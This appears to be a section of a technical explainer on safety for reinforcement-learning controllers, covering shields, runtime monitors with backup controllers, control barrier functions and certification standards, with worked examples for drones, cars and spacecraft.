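In the article's example, a drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and the wind blows from the southwest. Flying north moves the drone one cell north or northeast, and flying east moves it one cell east or northeast. The part of the game shown in the article has only these two actions. Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D.

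The program works backwards from the building. It starts with the set of unsafe states, $D_0$, and repeatedly adds every state from which the wind can force the drone into the set:

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{\,s:\ \text{for every action } a,\ \text{some outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } D_k\,\}$$

| Round | Cells added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5A, 5B, 5C, 5D | The building |
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | From 4A, the wind can push the drone into 5B whether it flies north or east |
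| 2 | 3A, 3B | From 3B, it can push the drone into 4C |
| 3 | 2A | From 2A, it can push the drone into 3B |
| 4 | None | The program stops |

A drone in 2A is three columns from the building and hasn't broken any rules. But if the wind pushes it northeast three times, it passes through 3B and 4C and hits the building at 5D.

The remaining cells form the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if every outcome stays inside it. From 1A, the shield lets the drone fly north, because 1B and 2B are both safe. It blocks flying east, because the drone could end up in 2A. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game. The shield is as permissive as possible, since it blocks an action only if the wind could then force a crash.

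### Filtering choices and replacing them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both prevent the same violations, but they affect learning differently.

Pre-shielding is easy to add to PPO and deep Q-learning, which have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. With the gearbox table, the controller would choose the allowed action with the highest entry. Other algorithms may have no way to use such a list.

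A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, because it only overwrites the output, but it can mislead the agent. Suppose the drone in 1A proposes flying east, the shield sends it north, and the drone earns a reward. If the algorithm credits the reward to "east", the agent will keep proposing east. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise crediting the action the drone actually took. That leaves the value of "east" unchanged, so an agent that initially overvalued it may keep proposing it. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by also updating the blocked action's value, as if the action had earned no reward.

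Replacing actions can also slow exploration. To limit the disruption, the shield can pick the agent's second choice or the safe action most similar to the agent's first choice.

Könighofer and colleagues note that an algorithm which converges without a shield still converges with one, as long as the shield doesn't change. This is because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. But the agent may never learn that buildings are dangerous, because the shield never lets it hit one. In that case, engineers have to leave the shield on after training.

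### Accepting a small risk

A worst-case shield blocks an action if even a one-in-a-billion outcome could lead to a crash. If every action has such an outcome, no shield exists. For example, sensors and motors occasionally fail, so a model that ignores failures is too optimistic. But if the model allows them to fail at any moment, the drone can be left with no safe action.

A probabilistic shield allows a small risk $\varepsilon$ over the next $h$ steps. The program first calculates $p_h(s)$, the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that any policy could achieve from state $s$. This is 1 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere, $p_0(s)=0$ and

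$$p_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,p_{h-1}(s')$$

The shield allows action $a$ if the sum for that action is at most $\varepsilon$. The horizon $h$ might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. It has to be finite in many systems, because an event with a small but constant chance at each step will almost certainly happen eventually.

This test has a serious flaw, which Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate with a four-step example. At each step, the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails 10% of the time. The limit is a 10% chance of failure over all four steps. At the first step, the agent could take B once and A from then on, for a total risk of 10%, so the shield allows B. If B causes no failure, the same calculation at the next step gives the same answer, because it leaves out the risk already taken. An agent that takes B every time fails with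 probability

$$1-0.9^4\approx 34\%$$

although each action passed the test. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness. A shield could count past risks, but they consider such shields conservative and hard to compute. It could also forbid B altogether, but in other models a rule that strict may leave the agent with no action at all.

### Keeping the total risk below the limit

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is an MDP in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with at least one safe policy.

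The proof uses a drone that arrives at site 1 or site 2 with equal probability. At each site it can land safely or take an action that certainly crashes it, and the limit is a 50% chance of a crash. A policy that crashes at only one site meets the limit, but a policy that crashes at both does not. When the drone reaches site 1 and the policy proposes the crash, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at site 2. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action at both sites, the risk of a crash can reach 100%.

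Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up the risk taken so far and assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. In the four-step example, taking B at the first step uses up the whole 10%, so the shield blocks B after that. But the optimistic shield allows the crash at both landing sites. Their pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It guarantees the limit, but the agent may take B only at the last step, after taking A three times.

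A third type starts as a worst-case shield and then allows more choices. The program goes through a log of choices the agent has tried to make. It adds a choice to the allowed list only if the most dangerous policy the enlarged list permits still meets the limit. At the landing sites, it might accept the crash at site 1 and would then have to reject the crash at site 2. The program can use an old log or update the shield between episodes. It can't safely update the shield during an episode, because it would then allow the crash at whichever site the drone happened to reach.

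The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety. Each pair of figures gives the probability of a crash and the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Limit of 5% | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%, all | 24.0%, all |
| Worst-case | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 20.7% |
| Limits the risk added by each action | 0.1%, 21.1% | 24.0%, all |
| Grows between episodes | 4.9%, 25.4% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
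| Built from a log | 5.0%, 25.9% | 20.0%, 65.6% |

The shield that evaluated each action separately went from blocking almost everything to blocking nothing. The growing shields used most of the permitted risk without exceeding it. They were fast enough for many machines, answering at least 700 queries per second on one processor core. But the guarantee depends on the engineer knowing every transition probability in the MDP exactly.

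### Two trials with delivery drones

Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on simulated drones that learned by PPO. The shield filtered the available actions before the drone chose one. In the first trial, a drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or another drone. The shield's model assumed the other drone was trying to collide, so the guarantee held however the second drone flew.

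The shielded agent never collided, even during training, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. Avoiding the second drone was the hardest part of the task, and the shield handled it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and deliver about as well as the shielded one, but only after many violations.

In the second trial, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. Könighofer and colleagues compared shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap where it could easily hit a building. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around the building and earned less reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them.

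The agents with these two thresholds also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the one allowed no risk. A moderately strict shield can help an agent learn because the agent wastes less time on routes that end in a crash.

A shield that allows a 3% crash risk over the next 20 steps repeats the test at every step, so the crash risk over a whole flight can be higher than the threshold, as in the four-step example. In both trials, the shield also had an accurate model of a small grid, but no engineer has an accurate model of a real city.

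### Shielding continuous motion

A real drone or car moves continuously, rather than from cell to cell. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) proposed a method for continuous systems called justified speculative control. Engineers write equations of motion and a condition under which each action is allowed, instead of listing states. They then use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that any controller that obeys the conditions is safe.

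Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. It travels at speed $v$, can accelerate at $a$ or brake at $b$, and makes a decision every $T$ seconds. It may accelerate only if

$$d\ \ge\ vT+\tfrac{1}{2}aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before its next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $a=2$, $b=5$ and $T=0.5$, the car needs about 54 metres. If it has more room than that, the agent can explore freely. Otherwise the agent has to choose an action whose own condition still holds, such as braking. One formula covers every speed and distance, so the proof doesn't depend on a grid.

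The method adds a monitor that compares the car's actual motion with the equations. Half a second of braking should slow the car from 20 to 17.5 metres per second. If the road is icy and the car is still travelling at 19.5, the equations are wrong and the proof no longer applies. The agent may then try actions that the conditions would have forbidden, because those conditions came from the failed model and obeying them may not be the safest choice. Fulton and Platzer have the agent learn to move back towards states where the model is accurate.

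This is a reasonable way to use learning where engineers have no valid model, but the guarantee no longer holds when it is most needed. The monitor also detects the ice only after the car has started to slide. Braking at 1 metre per second per second, the car needs 200 metres to stop, and it may have kept a gap of only 54 metres. Many engineers would prefer to switch to a conventional backup controller at that point.

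### When the model is wrong or missing

The most serious objection to shields is that they need the kind of model RL is supposed to make unnecessary. If the model leaves out a hazard, the shield doesn't protect against it. Several papers from 2026 try to replace exact knowledge with data.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each transition probability from samples and calculate a range that probably contains the true value. The shield then assumes the worst value in each range. The ranges have to be wide because they must all be correct at once. Suppose the model has 10,000 transitions and the engineer wants 95% confidence that every range is correct. If a particular crash never happens in 1,000 samples of an action, its probability could still be as high as 1.3%.

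Their shield also keeps track of how much risk remains. The agent starts with a budget $y$, the permitted probability of a violation. With each action, it has to assign a budget $v(s')$ to every state that could follow, such that

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\ \le\ y$$

where $P$ ranges over all the probabilities that fit the data. An unsafe state always takes a budget of 1. In the four-step example, assume that the 10% is known exactly. An agent that takes B needs $0.1\times 1+0.9\,v\le 0.1$, so $v$ has to be 0 and it can never take B again. If it takes A, it keeps its budget of 0.1 for later.

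Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, when the shield tracks the model's full state, an agent using this shield can do as well as any policy that is safe for every probability in the ranges. This is compatible with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because the two kinds of shield receive different information. Before the drone arrives at one of the two landing sites, the agent must divide its budget between them. It can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both. The shield therefore has a record of what the agent would have been allowed to do at the site it doesn't reach.

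In experiments with three kinds of simulated task, shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often failed to meet the safety requirement when data were limited. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward until they had more data. With too few samples, the probability ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The evidence on safety is thin, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each experiment three seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were free of violations, the true violation rate could still be about 6%.

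The guarantee holds only if the engineer has a finite model of everything relevant to safety, and a simulator or earlier data with enough samples of every action in every state. The engineer also has to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. Without that knowledge, no number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. If the samples come from a simulator that never freezes the altitude sensor, the shield will be robust to other errors but not to a frozen sensor.

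Sometimes the only data available are records of how a machine has operated. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from such a fixed dataset and use it to limit how a new policy may differ from the old one. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved performance, especially when data were scarce.

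Galesloot and colleagues use a simple formula for the ranges and point out that tighter formulas exist. In the example with 10,000 transitions and 1,000 samples, the simple formula gives a margin of 8 percentage points on each side. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 64,000 samples of each action in each state. Their guarantee requires a known list of unsafe states and possible transitions. It also does not account for past risk, so the total risk can exceed the threshold, as it does in the four-step example.

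### Learning the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the agent trains. The engineer supplies the possible transitions, and the program estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

In one test, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes, despite a penalty for crashing. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% achieved by a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the adaptive shield also reduced the reward from 30 to 8, while the shield computed from the true probabilities reduced it to 20.

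The results also depended heavily on the horizon. In another test, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or less let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

An adaptive shield has trouble telling a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show that the unfamiliar action is safe. So Brorholt and colleagues let the agent bypass the shield when it explores at random, which it does 5% of the time. Their method therefore reduces accidents during training but can't rule them out, so it doesn't answer the original objection to exploration.

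Caution can even make the final policy less safe. In a test with two aircraft, the shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it had already tried, because better routes looked riskier for lack of data. The default method for estimating the ranges has no statistical guarantee. An alternative has one, but it needs more data and in some tests never became precise enough. Each update to the shield changes which actions the agent can take, so rewards often dropped afterward. The guarantee that learning converges under a shield assumes that the shield stays the same.

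### Too many states and too much caution

Removing irrelevant details from the model can make it much smaller, and Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle models with billions of states. A physical machine with six or more variables can still have more states than that.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, trains two policies at once instead of calculating a full shield in advance. The task policy is trained to earn reward, and the backup policy is trained only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the machine takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below the limit for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

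To keep the total risk below $\varepsilon$, the limits for the individual steps must add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. The simplest way is to divide $\varepsilon$ equally among the steps. In the four-step example, each step gets 2.5%, so the shield always blocks B and the agent never uses the 10% it is allowed. Goodall and Belardinelli call this overly conservative and suggest carrying unused risk forward.

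How much the method guarantees depends on what the engineer knows:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the limit holds from the start of training.
- If the program estimates the probabilities, the limit holds with high confidence after enough visits to every state and action. The number of visits grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which a danger must show up and $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error. For 20 steps and an error of 0.01, this factor alone is 4 million.
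- If the program learns the risk directly, without a model, the proof covers only the result that learning eventually converges to.

In every case, the backup policy has to be safe enough from all starting states. An agent that starts with no knowledge and no model doesn't have such a policy yet.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the first version with ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides a risk budget among the possible next states. Both shields had access to the full model.

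| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety, reward | ProbShield: safety, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

ProbShield can in theory find the best policy within the limit, but RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. This is because ProbShield's agent has to divide a budget, which gives it many more choices to learn about. Each method fell slightly short of the requirement on one task, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error.

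For larger problems, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen replaces the explicit model. In tests on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before it runs out of oxygen, the agent earned more than the rival methods but still had a few violations. The neural network lets the method handle more states, but the guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the learned predictions. Nobody has verified the network that makes them, so the original difficulty of checking a neural network remains.

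### What the shield cannot see

The guarantees discussed so far assume that the shield receives the machine's exact state. Suppose the drone could be in either 1A or 1B. It may fly north from both cells but east only from 1B, so the shield has to block east. If the drone could also be in 2A, no action is safe in all three cells, so the shield has no action it can allow.

Könighofer and colleagues describe shields for systems modelled as partially observable MDPs, where the agent cannot observe the full state directly. The exact calculation is hard, and in some cases no algorithm can do it, so these shields allow only some of the safe actions. They have worked on non-trivial examples, but their guarantee requires a correct model of how observations relate to states. The neural version of RECREG instead summarises past camera images, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of what the network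 has learned.

Perception errors are worse, because the shield may receive a definite but wrong state. A margin can cover small errors, such as the error in a rev counter accurate to within 5%, but not a vision system that reports an empty cell where there is a building. The shield will then let the drone fly into the building, even though its calculation is correct for the state it received.

An engineer can include such mistakes in a probabilistic model, and a robust shield can allow for uncertainty about how common they are. But the model also has to describe how likely one mistake is to follow another. If a camera misses a building in 1% of images and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it five times in a row is one in ten billion. But if the camera misses the building because the sun is low behind it, it will probably miss it in the next four images too.

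## How do runtime monitors and backup controllers limit a learned policy?

Computing a shield requires a model small enough to search, and a real car or aircraft often has too many states. But engineers usually have a conventional controller that can bring the machine back to safety. They can let the learned policy run the machine and switch to this backup controller when a runtime monitor detects danger.

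The US Air Force already protects human pilots in this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that it was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's response didn't depend on why the aircraft was diving, so the same idea can work when a neural network is flying.

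### The Simplex architecture

In what engineers call the Simplex architecture, a monitor decides whether a high-performance controller or a high-assurance backup controls the motors. Crenshaw (2008) cites a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes switching between the two. The high-performance controller can be an unverified neural network. The backup is simple enough to verify by conventional means, and may do no more than stop the machine.

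*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adapts the architecture to neural networks and tests it on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The network runs in one virtual machine, while the monitor and the backup run in another, so a crash or cyberattack in the first can't easily spread to the second. The backup also takes over if the network's command arrives late, which can happen because graphics processors are fast on average but sometimes take much longer than usual.

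Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller itself.

### Switching while the car can still stop

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still save the machine. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it can use the same condition as Fulton and Platzer's shield. Take the same car, which travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second per second or accelerate at 2, but check it every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5. Braking at once takes 40 metres, and the monitor must switch to the backup unless the remaining distance $d$ satisfies

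$$d\ \ge\ 20\times 0.1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 0.1^2+\frac{(20+2\times 0.1)^2}{2\times 5}\ \approx\ 42.8\text{ metres}$$

Suppose the car is 42.9 metres from the obstacle, so the policy keeps control. The policy then accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, the car is 40.89 metres from the obstacle and needs 40.80 metres to stop. The backup controller brakes, and the car stops 9 centimetres short of the obstacle. If the monitor had allowed the same acceleration at 42.7 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle.

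This calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly. If they take another 0.2 seconds, during which the car keeps accelerating, the limit rises to 48.5 metres.

For most machines, no simple formula gives the states from which the backup can recover. Nesti and colleagues calculated a region from which the backup always returns their pendulum to balance, and their system switches to the backup before the pendulum leaves that region. For the rover, they couldn't write equations that covered every danger, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

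A monitor can also simulate the backup while the machine is running. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated pendulum that must stay within about 57° of upright. At each step, the monitor predicts where the policy's command would lead and simulates up to 100 steps of the backup from there. If the pendulum would leave that range at any point, the backup takes over. This is less cautious than the rule for the car, because it tests the command the policy has given rather than the worst one it could give.

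Simulation takes more computing power, but the engineer doesn't have to map the recoverable region in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) goes further and replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation.

### Changing the command as little as possible

With a Simplex switch, the car can accelerate freely until 42.8 metres remain, and then it has to brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function corrects the policy earlier and more gently. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands $u$ for which

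$$\dot h(x,u)+\alpha\,h(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the system gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may move toward that edge. At the edge, $h$ is zero and may not fall, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. A barrier certificate proves this for one policy, but this filter works with any policy because it corrects the policy's commands.

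At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy wanted:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)+\alpha\,h(x)\ge 0$$

The set $U$ contains the commands the machine can physically carry out. For many machines, the condition is linear in $u$, and a computer can solve the problem in milliseconds.

For the car, $h$ can be the distance left over after braking, $d-v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking rate. The condition then becomes

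$$u\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, a policy that asks for full acceleration gets the following:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance $h$ | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s², as requested |
| 60 m | 20 m | Hold speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

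A larger $\alpha$ delays the corrections but makes them more abrupt. With $\alpha=4$, the car may use full acceleration until 47 metres remain.

Sometimes no available command satisfies the filter's safety condition. For example, if a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, the filter requires braking at 6.25 metres per second per second, which is more than the car can manage. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) handles such cases by letting the command violate the condition, subject to a penalty. The filter then always produces a command, but no longer guarantees that it is safe.

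The inequality also assumes that the filter acts continuously, while a real computer acts in steps. For simulated robots that control their acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues found that accounting for these steps in their proof could use up most of the safety margin, so they relied on tests instead.

A filter for a group of robots has to account for every pair. Twenty robots form 190 pairs, and the joint calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time available for each decision.

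### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the policy's input resembles its training data, because a policy is more likely to fail in conditions it has never seen. This is called out-of-distribution detection. One simple method measures how far an input $x$ is from the average training input $\mu$:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the inputs vary and which ones vary together. In third gear, for example, a high speed normally goes with high revs. A high speed with low revs therefore gets a high score, even if each value is common on its own. With camera images, engineers usually apply the formula to numbers from inside the neural network instead of to the pixels.

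The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm for 0.1% of familiar inputs. At ten checks a second, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour and three or four genuine ones. More than nine in ten alarms are false, so a monitor that makes the car brake hard at every alarm is itself dangerous.

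The engineer could make the monitor wait for five alarms in a row, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 8 metres between the first and the fifth. The 95% figure is also uncertain, because engineers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought of.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss a dangerous fault or react to one the policy can handle. If a drone's altitude sensor freezes at 50 metres, each reading looks normal, and only a monitor that compares readings over time can detect this. The policy that steered the InnoCube satellite coped with reaction-wheel faults that were missing from its training, so a monitor that reacted to the unfamiliar behaviour might have switched the policy off unnecessarily. Nesti and colleagues mention out-of-distribution detection as an option but did not test it.

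### Do policies come to depend on the filter?

As with a shield, an agent that trains with a filter may come to rely on it and behave dangerously without it.

Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents to balance the pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, with ten random seeds for each set-up. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to get within 20 metres while moving at less than 0.2 metres per second. The safety system enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached the target, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

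The table shows how often the final policies succeeded. The agents trained with PPO while a Simplex monitor simulated the backup controller at each step. Some also received a penalty whenever the backup intervened.

| Task | Penalty | Success with backup | Success without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
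| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the safety system, and that whether they do varies with the random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely. A Simplex switch with a precomputed safe set also caused fewer problems than a filter that makes small corrections. They think this is because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which gives the agent more varied experience. But the policies that worked best unaided generally came from agents trained with penalties for violations but no safety system, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft.

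Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained teams of three simulated robots with a barrier-function filter and soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep RL algorithm. Without the filter, the robots still reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision. During training, an agent could credit the filter's good results to its own unsafe proposals, as can happen with a post-shield. The filter also kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the agent never learned to escape them. Hamilton and colleagues had seen more dependence with PPO than with SAC, but this result shows that SAC doesn't prevent dependence.

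Collisions fell to 8% of episodes when the agents used a different RL algorithm and learned only from commands the robots had carried out. Gadipudi and colleagues then trained the policy to copy the filter's outputs in invented near-collisions as well, and no collisions occurred in 300 episodes. When the same policies controlled 16 robots instead of three, the robots collided in 7% of episodes. In 17 of 18 flights with real miniature quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact.

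These are good results for a policy without a filter, but 300 clean episodes are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 1%. A safety-critical machine would need to keep its filter, which gives reasons to train the policy with it. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy earned less reward if its training did not account for the filter's corrections. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a simulated quadrotor strayed about three times as far, by one measure, after its developers removed the safety system and the penalty for triggering it.

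A policy's dependence on the filter still matters when the filter stays on, because a dependent policy triggers it more often. A backup that fails in one intervention in a million meets the billion-hour target if the policy needs an intervention once per 1,000 hours. If the policy needs one every minute, the same backup fails about once every 17,000 hours.

### Tests in orbit and in fighter jets

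In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite (AFRL, 2026). The laboratory had trained the network with RL and tested it in simulation and on the ground before sending it to the satellite. Within one orbit, the network turned the satellite to its target and avoided hazardous conditions without human help.

The flight also carried two safety systems. A watchdog detects when the network is approaching an unverified situation, so that a backup can take over. Guardrails monitor the satellite's state and the network's commands, and intervene near preset limits. On this flight, both ran in "shadow mode", which means they only showed how they would have responded.

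The test therefore shows that an RL policy can steer a real satellite without these systems correcting it, but not that they could have rescued the satellite. Shadow mode is a sensible way to look for false alarms, because they do no harm there, but it can't test whether a handover works. AFRL didn't report in its announcement how often either system would have intervened. The flight was also short. An orbit at that height takes about an hour and a half, and that long without a failure can't rule out a rate of two failures per hour.

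*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) develops and tests a filter for this task that does control the spacecraft, enforcing a limit on where it points even when outside forces twist it. InnoCube's monitor was also active during its flights, but it could only switch off the policy.

The US military has tested AI control of fighter jets with a human as the backup. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that an AI agent flew a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2026. A test pilot stayed in the cockpit and could take control by flipping a switch. In earlier flights, an AI agent flew the X-62A, an experimental jet, in close-range mock combat. Smith does not say how the developers trained either agent, so we can't count these flights as evidence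 about RL.

The F-16 flights show that engineers can connect an AI agent to an ordinary fighter's controls without changing its core software, but not that the agent would be safe on its own. Smith doesn't report the number of flight hours or pilot takeovers, and we would need both to estimate how often the agent makes a dangerous mistake.

A pilot can respond to problems that no engineer anticipated, but may be too slow. In the 2016 dive, the F-16 lost more than 900 feet per second. A pilot who took five seconds to respond, as in the ACAS X simulations, would have lost another 4,500 feet.

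### When the backup cannot help

A backup controller is useful only if it has a safe action to take. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires a simple, verified controller that can maintain or restore safety once the learned one is no longer trustworthy. A satellite can drift and a rover can stop, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its backup must be a complete flight controller.

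Even stopping can be dangerous for a car on a motorway. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that other road users are hard to model because nobody knows what they will do next. Standing still may be the only action a program can prove safe at a busy junction, unless the engineer specifies safety tightly.

The backup also depends on a model of the machine. The limit of 42.8 metres assumes that the car can brake at 5 metres per second per second. If worn brakes allow only 4, the switch comes too late, and a car that starts braking at that distance hits the obstacle at 7.6 metres per second even though the backup works as intended.

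A monitor that uses the same sensors as the policy can make the same mistakes, as a shield can. If the distance sensor may read up to 5% too high, the monitor can switch to the backup controller at a reading of 45 metres instead of 42.8, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that simple redundancy is still vulnerable to shared faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A radar could check for obstacles that the policy's camera has missed, although heavy rain might affect both.

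Switching between the policy and the backup controller can itself cause harm. Suppose the backup takes over whenever a walking robot tilts by more than 12° and hands back control as soon as the tilt falls below 12°. If the policy keeps tilting the robot outwards, the two controllers may alternate many times a second, which engineers call chattering, and jerk the motors back and forth.

Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, and this can happen even if each controller works perfectly alone. Suppose a machine has two errors, $x$ and $y$. At each step, the first controller changes them from $(x,y)$ to $(2y,0)$, and the second changes them to $(0,2x)$. Either one removes both errors within two steps. But if they take turns, starting from $(0,1)$, the errors go

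$$(0,1)\to(2,0)\to(0,4)\to(8,0)\to(0,16)$$

and the machine soon goes out of control.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting different limits for taking over and handing back. The backup might take over at 12° and keep control until the tilt falls below 8°. This prevents rapid switching, but the slower backup controls the machine for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs with several backups, which can make the system less cautious. The engineer then has to verify each backup and decide when to use it.

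### The aviation standard

The aviation standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It divides the safety system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which is its name for the backup. A human can serve as the recovery function, as in the F-16 tests. Examples in the standard include automatic ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones but says it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft.

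Under F3269, a manufacturer can monitor a complex function in flight instead of showing in advance that it is safe. The manufacturer can use a function without the usual development records and upgrade it after certification with fewer changes to the approval, but the safety system's own parts must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The standard also includes requirements for setting safe boundaries and an example of how to handle delays, the two factors that determined the 42.8 metres for the car.

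Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain the thinking behind this revision of the standard. ASTM says only that it expects the practice to help manufacturers gain acceptance for functions that have been difficult to certify. The manufacturer still has to show that its monitor switches to the backup in time and that the backup works.

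## What evidence do regulators and safety engineers ask for?

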